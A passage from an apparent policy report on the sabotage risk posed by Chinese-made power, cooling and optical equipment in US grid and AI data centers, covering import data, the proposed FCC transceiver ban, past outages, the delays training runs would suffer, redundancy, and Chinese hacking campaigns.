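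The department appears not to have issued an implementing rule by early December. The deadline may slip, as it did in 2020, but the department can act before issuing rules. In 2020, it claimed the authority to prohibit purchases at any time while it was still writing the rules. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk power system executive order adds a new grid supply chain compliance* (2026) lists the same possibility among the open issues under the new order. A ban limited to military sites, like the one of December 2020, would be the easiest first step.

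### Transformer imports and lead times

Chinese-made units were a small part of the American transformer supply when the first order was signed. US International Trade Commission figures compiled by Secure the Grid show that the United States imported 366 Chinese transformers rated above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA) from 2006 to 2020. Of these, 294 were above 100 MVA, enough to carry the output of a power station of roughly 100 megawatts. Imports of these larger units rose from 25 in 2019 to 54 in 2020, the highest number in the series. The same data show 211 imports above 100 MVA from 2009 to 2018, which is consistent with an Energy Department official's often-quoted figure of more than 200 Chinese transformers in ten years.

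For comparison, the department's 2022 supply chain review counted about 750 large transformers bought in the United States in 2019, of which 617 were imported. China's share of those imports was therefore around 5%. It may have grown since, because buyers facing a shortage have more reason to accept any supplier that can deliver.

Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand that year, and that imports would provide about 80% of that supply. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. With a 128-week wait, a transformer ordered on the day of the new executive order would arrive in early 2029.

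Those waits limit what the government can safely demand. Utilities can stop ordering Chinese transformers with modest harm to the country as a whole, although a particular project may lose its only early delivery date. Removing a working transformer without a spare could leave a substation weaker for more than two years, a certain loss of reliability to guard against an attack that may never come. Replacing only the transformer's monitor and controls would usually make more sense.

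More American factories would help, but they would also need materials such as the special steel used in transformer cores. In 2019, E&E News cited a 2017 Energy Department finding that only one American company made this steel. On April 20, 2026, President Trump determined that transformers, core steel and other grid equipment were essential to national defense, according to PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules. Such a determination can allow government support for production, though building factories and training workers takes years.

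Utility Dive's *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that China makes 80% or more of the world's lithium-ion battery cells. A strict rule on Chinese cells would therefore cut off most of the world's supply. A rule on who provides and operates the batteries' controls would address sabotage more directly and leave developers more choice.

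### What the industry expects it to cost

The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, responded cautiously to the August order, telling Utility Dive that its members would work with the department to keep electricity reliable and affordable. The group had estimated that American utilities would invest $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029, so even a small increase in equipment prices would be expensive. Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association wanted much more clarity about covered entities. She thought software would be especially hard to classify, since one program may contain code from developers in several countries.

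Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* said compliance could make projects more expensive and slower to build. Pillsbury advised developers and lenders to start tracing their equipment and to settle in their contracts who would pay for delays or replacements. By November the complaints had become more specific. Trabish (2026) reported in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* that companies supported the goal of a secure grid but feared that rules based on geography would threaten investment.

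None of these groups has published a reliable estimate of the total cost, and they could hardly do so before the department decides which equipment to restrict. One person interviewed by Deseret News (2026) expected no effect on Utah electricity rates if the government was "surgical" and concentrated on the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries. The local utility, Rocky Mountain Power, did not seem to expect an increase either, because it had begun removing foreign security threats from its system years earlier.

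## Chinese-made equipment in American AI data centers

Data centers buy many of the same transformers and batteries as utilities, and compete with them for scarce equipment. An AI data center also needs powerful cooling, as well as optical parts to link tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies make most of the world's optical transceivers for data centers, and China supplies most of the lithium-ion batteries the United States imports. China supplies only a small share of American imports of switchgear and servers.

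### Power, cooling and data equipment

Electricity reaches a large AI campus over high-voltage lines. A transformer in the campus substation lowers the voltage, and smaller ones beside the buildings lower it again. Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers and the relays that control them) distributes the current and cuts off faulty circuits. Modern relays can usually take commands over the site's network, so staff can open a breaker without standing next to it. A service company that the operator has let into that network, or an intruder who has broken into it, can also reach the relays.

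If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the site on batteries while the backup generators start. Makers of UPSs and generators sell remote monitoring, which can warn of a weak battery or a low fuel tank. In 2022 the security company Armis found flaws that let attackers take over some internet-connected UPS models from APC, a brand of France's Schneider Electric. Those models were smaller than the ones in large AI halls, but they connected to their maker over the internet, as do the Chinese inverters that worry governments. Some sites also install large lithium batteries, partly because an operator that promises to draw less power at peak times may get a grid connection sooner. Like a utility's batteries, these systems have inverters and controllers.

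Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. In newer AI halls, liquid carries the heat away from metal plates on the chips. A coolant distribution unit pumps this liquid and transfers the heat to a separate water loop, and chillers or other outdoor coolers release it outside. Building controls set the temperatures and run the pumps and fans. Manufacturers and maintenance contractors often have remote access to this equipment. The building controls are probably the most sensitive part, because one system can control many machines, as the software that manages a network of Huawei base stations can.

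Data travels between distant chips as light in optical fibers, with a transceiver at each end. A transceiver plugs into a switch or server, which controls it, so it has no connection of its own to its maker. According to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, a single cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips contains nearly 18,500 transceivers, and a typical AI data center contains millions.

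### How much of the equipment is Chinese

*America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, has the most detailed figures for power equipment. The coalition lobbies for American producers and wants more trade protection, but it used official customs data. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) estimates worldwide market shares for transceivers.

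| Equipment | Usual remote access | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Through monitors and controls, if connected | 10% of US imports by value, 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Switchgear | Through digital relays, if connected | 6% of US imports by value, 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| UPS and batteries | Common | 59% of US lithium-ion battery imports by value, 2025; no figure for complete UPS units | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
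| Backup generators | Common, often optional | No figure | |
| Chillers and liquid cooling | Common | No figure | |
| Building controls | Common | No figure | |
| Servers | Through a management chip on the operator's network | 4% of US imports by value, 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Optical transceivers | None of their own | About two-thirds of units worldwide, 2025 | Counterpoint Research |

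These figures do not measure what is inside AI data centers. The customs category for transformers also includes power supplies, chargers and the electronics of UPS units, and the lithium-ion battery category includes car batteries. According to the coalition, lead-acid batteries meet about 90% of American UPS demand, so the 59% is a better guide to the large batteries outside the building than to those in the UPS.

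About two-thirds of the battery cells that Americans installed in 2025 were imported, so if China made 59% of those imports, it made roughly 40% of all the cells installed. Many of the other cells probably contained Chinese material, because China makes 99% of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for large installations. That gives Beijing leverage over supply, but it can't use cathode material for remote sabotage because the material contains no electronics.

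Other published figures for transformers are higher. Techstrong IT reports a Chinese share near 30% in certain transformer and switchgear categories, which may be narrower than the customs categories. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* cites Wood Mackenzie data showing that imports of Chinese "high-power" transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025. The United States bought only about 750 large transformers in 2019, so most of the 8,000 must be much smaller units, perhaps like those installed beside data center buildings.

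Some Chinese equipment may also reach the United States as imports from other countries. From 2020 to 2025, Chinese exports in the transformer category to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion, and American imports from Vietnam grew by almost as much. The coalition suspects that exporters are rerouting Chinese goods to avoid tariffs. The similar increases are weak evidence of that, because Vietnamese factories may be using the Chinese goods in their own products. In either case, the 10% figure would exclude the Chinese electronics in these imports.

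There is even less data on cooling equipment. The coalition combines it with chips, cables and network equipment in a $328 billion group and gives no Chinese share. American, European and Japanese brands are prominent in chillers, generators and building controls, but ABB's parts on port cranes showed that a Western brand does not guarantee Western assembly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, recommends that the Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage buying the components from China.

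### Warnings about sabotage of AI sites

The best-known warning comes from Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security. Its 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, considers a national project to build AI more capable than any human. The report argues that using existing supply chains could put "CCP [Chinese Communist Party] trojan horses" deep inside the project's data centers. A passage in The Daily Beast extends the warning to electrical and cooling equipment but gives no example of a compromised cooling unit.

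Gladstone's most definite claim is that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers", as quoted in Popular Information's *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*. If this is right, some transformers have at least an undocumented capability. But the quoted passage doesn't identify a specific transformer, and no finding has been publicly confirmed about the one the government sent to Sandia. Gladstone may have had access to secret information that would settle the matter, but readers can't check it.

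TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* cites Gladstone's estimate that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. The company redacted the method. That is responsible if the method works, but it prevents outsiders from testing the estimate or telling whether the attack depends on Chinese-made equipment.

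Gladstone also expected deliveries of Chinese generators, transformers and other critical parts to slow "mysteriously" as China kept more of them for its own use. This would be hard to recognise, because rising demand could also explain further delays. Waits for large transformers have already grown to as long as five years, from 24 to 30 months before 2020, according to the coalition.

Popular Information linked Gladstone's warning to Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, and said that Colossus relied on Chinese-made transformers. xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies", according to The Daily Beast. Even if Colossus does use Chinese transformers, that would not show that anyone had tampered with them.

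*The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) focuses less on where equipment is made than on who has access to it. It warns that in buildings where several companies rent space, a neighbouring tenant or short-term contractor could swap an ordinary component for an altered one. It adds that flaws often turn up in management and cooling systems. Shah is a former national security official at the Commerce Department. The article is mostly about theft of AI models and describes no actual case of such a swap, but someone with that access could also commit sabotage, and a purchase ban would not stop them.

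A commentary from Carnegie Mellon University argues against blanket restrictions on Chinese grid components because some are much riskier than others and restricting them all could delay equipment the United States needs. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines how weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment could keep the grid from meeting AI demand by 2030.

### The draft ban on Chinese optical transceivers

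On August 4, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, a narrower measure than the data center limits the Commerce Department had shelved earlier in the year. The story, republished by Aaj News as *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026), cited four people familiar with the matter, who said officials hoped to publish the ban in 2026 but might still change or drop it. As with drones and routers, the commission would bar all new models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers. Three industry officials separately confirmed the discussions to Hendel and Desrochers for *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (2026).

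Zhongji Innolight had the most to lose. In June, the Pentagon had added it to the list of companies it says work with the Chinese military. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the day after the Reuters story, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shares in three American competitors had risen by 7% to 18%.

The ban's stated purpose was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. Cignal AI (2026), a market research firm that covers optical equipment, sees "no bona fide security risk". It points out that a transceiver has no outside management connection and cannot store or analyse the data passing through it. The equipment that manages the transceiver is not Chinese, and many operators encrypt the link.

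Encryption is a good defense against espionage but a weaker one against sabotage, because it can't keep a link working. A modern transceiver has a small processor with its own firmware, which could in principle make it fail after a set number of hours without any outside signal. Technicians can replace one module in minutes, but replacing many thousands would take much longer, and the operator would need enough spares from another maker. Reuters' reports on the draft ban do not mention anyone finding such a function, so the public case for the ban rests on what the modules could do.

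### Who could replace Chinese transceivers

Chinese companies earn about 60% of worldwide transceiver revenue, according to Counterpoint Research. Innolight is the largest supplier, with about 27%, followed by the American company Coherent, with about 17%. Cignal AI, which measures the slightly different category of optical components for data networks, puts Innolight's share at 34% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. These shares are worldwide, but Cignal AI estimates that the largest American cloud companies provide more than 60% of Innolight's business, which would be over $1.5 billion in that quarter alone.

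Counterpoint Research says Western manufacturers could not absorb the Chinese companies' volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI thinks it would take years. Companies outside China already make most of the advanced lasers, so the shortage would be in factories that assemble and test the finished modules. Chinese module makers also depend on lasers and chips from American and Japanese companies, so a ban would reduce those companies' sales. Beijing could retaliate by withholding rare earths or other materials they need.

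The ban's effect depends largely on how the commission defines "new" and "Chinese". Cignal AI expects revised versions of today's modules to count as new, in which case the ban would soon affect ordinary purchases. Innolight has added factories in Southeast Asia and sells abroad under the name TeraHop, while Coherent makes some of its products in China. A rule based on where equipment is made might therefore restrict Coherent, an American company, and miss Innolight, a Chinese one. A rule based on ownership would avoid that problem but cut off more of the supply.

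### Industry pressure and a higher threshold

The Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, asked the commission on August 13 not to list transceivers. Weeks after the Reuters story, Microsoft and a handful of other companies met White House officials to warn about supply problems, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report. The council's general counsel, John Miller, said a ban could halt data center construction and that AI chips companies had already bought might sit unused. He probably overstated the immediate effect of a ban limited to new models, since buyers could still get existing ones for a time.

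In mid-September, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report citing the South China Morning Post, said the FCC had left transceivers out of its final rule on equipment authorization, an apparent win for the industry. The rule also tightened requirements for some equipment connected with companies on the Covered List, and the commission could still add transceivers to the list, as it had added routers and inverters.

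On September 25, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill to keep transceivers from Innolight and its Chinese rival Eoptolink out of sensitive government systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). Agencies would have five years to comply, and the Commerce and Defense secretaries could extend the ban to more companies. Supporters said Beijing could use the devices to disrupt access to American AI tools and the cloud. The bill would do little to prevent such disruption, because most of those services run in commercial data centers it would not cover.

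By November, the administration was considering a ban limited to modules that carry 3.2 terabits of data per second, two people told Reuters. Manufacturers do not expect to make many of these until 2028, and widespread installation would follow in 2029. A ban this narrow would give American companies time to build factories and might avoid a fight with Beijing. It makes less sense as protection against sabotage, because operators could keep installing slower Chinese modules, which are just as easy to sabotage. The House Select Committee on China urged the commission to go ahead and said a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres". By November 11, the commission had not publicly addressed the issue.

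### The FCC's rule on components

The commission's July rule against "logic bearing" parts from companies on the Covered List also affects data center equipment. It covers roughly those parts that process information, such as chips, but not cables or metal cases. A Taiwanese server maker cannot get a new model authorized if its circuit board carries a chip from a Huawei subsidiary. The rule also applies to a pump controller or the monitoring card in a UPS, if the device needs authorization.

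This rule restricts Innolight's parts only if the commission puts the company on the list. It could then cover new switches and servers that contain Innolight transceivers, as well as modules sold separately. Cignal AI asked in August whether a ban would apply to an Innolight module that Cisco had relabelled. Relabelling would probably not exempt the module under the component rule, since the parts would still come from Innolight.

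### What Executive Order 14421 covers on a customer's site

The August order on grid equipment lists backup generators, as well as UPS systems that support critical infrastructure. Nearly every large data center has both. An AI data center might well count as critical infrastructure, because the US government classifies information technology as a critical infrastructure sector.

But the order concerns the bulk-power system, and it's unclear how far that extends into a customer's property. A data center's UPS usually works at a few hundred volts, far below the order's 69-kilovolt threshold for power lines. The order may cover only the UPS systems and generators that keep utilities' control rooms and substations running. The 2020 order limited its equipment list to items used in bulk-power substations, control rooms and power stations, and the department could read the new one the same way.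 Under a broader reading, the department could tell a cloud company to disconnect or replace a UPS inside the company's own building.

It is harder to tell whether the order covers the campus substation. The order would almost certainly cover a transformer connected to a 230-kilovolt line if a utility owned it. A cloud company that owned the same transformer could argue that it serves one customer and is not needed to run the transmission network. The department could reply that suddenly losing a customer that uses several hundred megawatts would disturb that network. Some AI sites also generate their own electricity. A plant that sends power to the grid seems no different from any other power station, but one with no grid connection is probably outside the order.

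The FCC's inverter listing probably excludes an ordinary uninterruptible power supply, but it could include the inverter of a data center's large battery if the battery runs in parallel with the grid.

### How data center operators have responded

The cloud companies have said little in public. Microsoft declined to comment on its lobbying, and Amazon Web Services did not respond to Reuters. Developers usually want a site running within 18 months, so many cannot wait for a new transformer. Techstrong IT reports that companies are searching worldwide for scarce parts and often end up buying from China. The coalition reports that American utility executives who visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026 found that about half the units on the production floor were going to the United States.

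Crusoe, which is building a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants to get around the shortage. Older transformers with few electronics may also be harder to sabotage remotely, but the supply of closed power plants is limited.

Data center companies have moved away from Chinese suppliers before. China's share of American server imports by value fell from 51% in 2020 to 4% in 2025, as manufacturers expanded in Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam. That shift took steep tariffs and export controls on advanced chips. Repeating it with power equipment might be affordable, since electrical infrastructure makes up less than 10% of the cost of building a data center. Operators would probably accept higher prices more readily than a delay of a year or two, because their AI chips would lose value while they waited.

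## What sabotage of power or cooling could do to an AI data center

Nobody has publicly documented a case of sabotage through the power or cooling equipment of an AI data center. Iranian attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 caused regional outages, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, but those were military strikes from outside. The failures described below were all accidents, which are a better guide because servers overheat in the same way whether a technician's mistake or a hostile command stopped the chillers. A saboteur, however, could choose the moment and stop several chillers at once.

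### Accidents with power, cooling and batteries

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts voltage surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to put the line back into service, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers using about 1,500 megawatts (MW) switched to backup power, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Data Center Dynamics put the number of data centers at 60. Many of the sites had controls that count voltage dips and typically disconnect a site from the grid after three dips within a minute, until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours. NERC's review mentions no damage.

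A larger event followed in the same region on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line. Data centers using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest loss of this kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, has recorded. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Binding rules on how well data centers must tolerate voltage dips are not due until 2027.

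Cooling failures have done more harm to the computers' users. In late November 2025, staff and contractors at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, failed to follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze. The cooling system overloaded, and trading on CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, stopped for more than 10 hours. The site never lost power, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and caused several chillers to fail. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that temperatures inside passed 38°C (100°F) in freezing weather. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it, because the available information suggested the outage would be short.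 The trouble began about 12 hours before markets opened, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), so there was time to make a better decision.

OpenAI's Abilene campus had a similar accident. Winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days, Tom's Hardware reported. The outage also damaged relations between OpenAI and the site's developer, Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. This is the accident closest to the sabotage considered here, but neither company has published a technical account of it.

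The worst of these failures began with a fire on September 26, 2025, at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. The center was moving lithium batteries to the basement because an earlier fire elsewhere had shown the danger of keeping them near servers. Two subcontractors that were not registered for electrical work dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), which summarizes the state audit. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. Full recovery took 95 days. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including social costs. That is almost six times the center's own estimate.

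Much of that delay came from poor preparation. None of the 96 systems the fire destroyed had a standby server elsewhere, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The center also had no target times for recovery, so it began with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 10 took more than four weeks to restore.

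### How a training run saves its progress

Training an AI model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers in small steps on thousands of chips that work together. At intervals, the software saves a copy of these numbers, called a checkpoint, to storage. After a failure, it loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then.

Training runs are routinely interrupted because, in conventional training, the failure of one chip stops all the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs, the processors most used for AI, fails every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 of those minutes, so Meta, the researchers' employer, has had to make recovery mostly automatic. On a smaller cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, cooling accounted for only two of 678 interruptions, so Meta's engineers have much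 less experience with cooling failures than with chip failures.

The delay from an outage is a simple sum:

delay = work since the last save + repair time + restart time

If a failure is equally likely at any moment, the first term averages half the interval between saves, a standard result that *GoCkpt* (2025) also uses. Measurements roughly agree. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a cluster of 504 GPUs lost an average of 0.98 hours of work per failure during a phase of training with saves every 2.2 hours. For a run on 16,000 GPUs with saves every 30 minutes, *Checkmate* (2025) puts the average loss at 4,096 GPU-hours, or about 15 minutes of the whole cluster's time.

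Saving more often reduces this loss but takes time from training. A common formula for the best interval is √(2*δM*), where *δ* is the time one save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. The 504-GPU cluster averaged 56.2 hours between failures, so if a save took 30 seconds, the best interval would be about 58 minutes. Larger clusters fail more often and should save more often, so a sudden loss of power would rarely erase more than an hour or two of a large run.

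This is true only if the checkpoints survive. The Daejeon fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files that had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. A company that kept all its checkpoints in one building could lose months of training in a fire. Copying them elsewhere is quick, since a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can send in about 20 minutes.

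### The sum for four outages

The figures below assume that work is saved every two hours, so a stop loses an hour of work on average. They also assume a slower restart than Meta's 10 minutes, which applies when one machine fails and the rest are healthy. After a whole site stops, staff have to restore power in stages, get the coolant flowing and test the servers. The restart times of four hours after a brief stop and a day after a long one are guesses, as is the two weeks for installing a spare transformer. The wait for a new transformer is the 2025 average of 128 weeks.

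| Event | Work since last save | Repair | Restart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour power trip | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| A week of cooling repairs | 1 hour | 7 days | 1 day | About 8 days |
| Destroyed transformer, spare on site | 1 hour | 14 days | 1 day | About 15 days |
| Destroyed transformer, no spare | 1 hour | 128 weeks | 1 day | About 2.5 years |

For anything worse than a trip, repairs account for nearly all of the delay. If cooling repairs take a week, saving progress every ten minutes instead of every two hours would make no practical difference to the delay. Keeping the right spare pump in a warehouse might avoid most of it.

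Replacing a transformer with a spare could easily take more than two weeks. A large one can weigh hundreds of tons, and crews have to fill it with oil and test it before use. If the spare is in another state, the owner also needs a special truck or railcar and permission to move it.

The last row is a worst case that few companies would accept, in which a site depends entirely on one transformer and its owner only waits for a new one. If a campus had four equal transformers with no spare capacity and lost one, it could still run three-quarters of its chips. A training run with 60 days left would then take 80 days, a delay of 20 days, if its speed fell in proportion to the power. The owner could also look for a used transformer, as Crusoe did when new ones were scarce, or move the run.

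Even short delays are expensive. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that site's capital cost at $31.2 billion for 824 MW of computing equipment. If its owners write this off evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $17 million, and the eight-day cooling outage about $140 million. But an attacker who wants to slow a rival's AI work cares more about the eight lost days than the money.

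### What limits the damage

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company's new AI sites put about 140 kilowatts of equipment in each rack. That produces as much heat as 70 ordinary electric heaters in a space not much larger than a wardrobe. If the coolant stopped, the chips would probably overheat within minutes, far faster than the exchange's servers in Aurora. They would then slow down and switch off without relying on the building's controls, so a cooling failure should usually stop a run without destroying the chips. If it did destroy them, repairs would take as long as getting new chips.

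Data centers normally have more cooling units than they need, and backup power for at least part of the site. At its AI site near Atlanta, Microsoft left out on-site generators, UPS systems and duplicate power cables for the chips, because the local grid is reliable and omitting them saves money and construction time. This is reasonable for training, since a short blackout delays the work by only a few hours. It also removes several kinds of equipment that someone could tamper with. But the site depends on its grid connection, and the grid's record of accidental failures can't be used to estimate how often someone might attack it.

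Separate control networks and manual controls can shorten an outage. If the pumps' network has no link to the office network or the internet, an intruder can't easily use a stolen email password to reach the cooling system. If staff can also open valves and start pumps by hand, they may be able to keep part of the site running without the software. But relying on manual operation is risky. In the CME failure, the mistakes were human and the first repairs did further damage, so staff need to practise manual operation before an emergency.

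A large company's best protection is probably having other sites. Microsoft has linked its AI sites with a dedicated fiber network, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes an executive or engineer as saying that training now takes "multiples" of one data center. If one site were damaged, a company could load the latest checkpoint at another and take chips from less urgent work, such as serving customers. The training run might then lose only a day or two, even if the damaged site stayed shut for months.

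Spreading one training run over several buildings helps only if the software can continue after losing one. With conventional training, a failure in any building stops the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model, and can put the groups in different buildings. When one group fails, the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. If five equal groups were in five buildings, training would continue at about 80% of full speed after the loss of one building. But neighbouring buildings often share a substation, so losing one substation may stop several groups.

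### How one maker's firmware could defeat redundancy

Redundancy works when machines fail for separate reasons. Suppose a site needs one cooling unit and has two, and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

A common-mode failure hits several units for the same reason. In one simple model, a fraction *β* of all failures are common-mode. If each of two redundant units is out for a fraction *p* of the time, both are out for a fraction of about ((1 − *β*)*p*)² + *βp*. With *p* at 1% and *β* at 5%, both are out 0.06% of the time, or about five hours a year, roughly six times as long as if failures were independent. If both units run the same firmware and its maker deliberately stops them, the second unit gives no protection.

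The Virginia events were accidental common-mode failures. Protection systems at dozens of data centers reacted to voltage dips in much the same way, so the sites disconnected from the grid together although nothing was wrong with them. NERC attributes this partly to equipment vendors' controls and partly to settings chosen by the sites' owners. The Deye shutdown showed that a manufacturer's software can also disable functioning equipment in many places.

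A site can reduce this risk by buying from several makers. For example, a site that needs eight chillers might have ten. If all ten come from one maker, sabotaged firmware from that maker could stop all the cooling. If five come from each of two makers, the site would still have five working chillers, enough for about 60% of its heat, and could keep training models at a lower speed. To keep running at full speed, it would need eight from each maker, which few owners would pay for. Two brands also require two stocks of spare parts and more staff training.

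Buying different brands of chiller may not give a data center real diversity, because two chiller companies can buy the same controller from a third. Shared building controls, or a maintenance contractor with access to every chiller, can also undo the benefit of using different brands. An owner who wants real diversity has to check who makes each chiller's controller and firmware, and who can log in.

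Installing each update on one unit first, and waiting before updating the rest, would catch many accidental faults and some deliberate ones, but not code set to activate on a particular date. To guard against such code, the site needs some equipment that the same firmware can't stop, such as a pump with a manual starter.

### How long the delay would be

Sabotage of power or cooling at one site would most likely delay a training run by a few hours to about two weeks, provided the checkpoints survive, the chips shut down undamaged and the owner can get replacement parts. A large company with idle chips elsewhere could shorten the longer delays considerably. If the attack destroyed equipment that had no spare, the delay could be a month or more, depending on how much of the site could keep running.

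Gladstone AI's estimate of six months to a year is far above this range. An outage that long is possible if the attack destroys a part that takes as long to replace and the site has no spare or workaround. TIME also reports that Gladstone heard of an attack on a component at a top American company's data center that would have shut the site for months if it had worked. The public account omits the company's name, the component, and whether the attackers got in through the equipment. The reported attack is a reason to take the longer estimate seriously, but it is too little evidence for a forecast.

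An attacker who could stop many sites at once could more plausibly delay a whole project by several months. Moving the run would be much harder, and the sites would compete for the same spares and repair crews. Such an attack could be possible if most of a company's sites used one maker's firmware in the same critical equipment. Published import and market figures don't show whether any AI company depends on a single maker in this way.

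Such an attack would also be hard to repeat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists chip cooling and nearby power plants among the targets a state might attack to stop a rival from getting far ahead in AI, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether repeated sabotage is viable. Repeated sabotage through one maker's equipment probably isn't viable, at least against an alert owner, who would disconnect that maker's other machines after the first attack. An eight-day stop every three months would take up about 9% of a project's time, but a single stop would delay it by little more than a week. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says that sabotage may do little to stop progress that comes from small amounts of further training on existing models. That work needs fewer chips and is easier to move.

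## Whether excluding suppliers by country reduces the risk

An AI company can protect itself against one maker's firmware by mixing brands and keeping spares. Most of the governments in the earlier cases took the blunter step of restricting Chinese suppliers as a group. How much this reduces the risk of sabotage depends on how an attacker would get in, and the best-documented Chinese intrusions did not use Chinese equipment.

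### The case for exclusion

A government can justify excluding a supplier without finding a hidden part in its equipment. Inspectors can approve the firmware a crane has today, but the maker will keep sending updates for the decades the crane is in use. The security of a crane bought in 2026 therefore also depends on how the Chinese government behaves in the 2040s.

Dependence on Chinese suppliers also gives China leverage over a country whose equipment has not been compromised. China could withhold spare parts or battery cells in a crisis, which firewalls cannot prevent. The American grid order of August 2026 lists this danger alongside digital backdoors, according to Foley & Lardner.

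Waiting makes exclusion more expensive. The United States is spending about $5 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from small carriers' networks. If those carriers had originally bought from Ericsson or Nokia, the only extra cost would have been the difference in price. This is the best argument for the American idea of banning only the next generation of optical transceivers, which almost nobody has installed yet.

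### How Chinese hackers entered Western infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to the Chinese state, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The hackers usually got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and other internet-facing equipment, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the American cyber defense agency, CISA, and its partners. The advisory names products from Fortinet, Ivanti, Netgear, Citrix and Cisco, all American companies. In one confirmed case, the hackers probably got in through an unpatched Fortinet firewall.

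Once inside, the group stole administrators' passwords and logged in as if its members were staff. It rarely used malware, so antivirus software had little to detect. In some networks it kept its access for at least five years. According to CISA, the hackers could in some cases have interfered with the air conditioning in server rooms or with energy and water controls. Even in a building with no Chinese-made chillers, they could therefore have attempted the kind of cooling attack that worries AI companies.

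Salt Typhoon is a separate campaign, and the public evidence about it concerns espionage. In a joint advisory in August 2025, agencies from 13 countries said the hackers had been active since at least 2021 and concentrated on telecom companies' large routers. The hackers exploited publicly known flaws in equipment from Ivanti, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, and the agencies had not seen them use a previously unknown one. The agencies suspected the hackers might also target other makers' products, including routers from Nokia, one of the main alternatives to Huawei.

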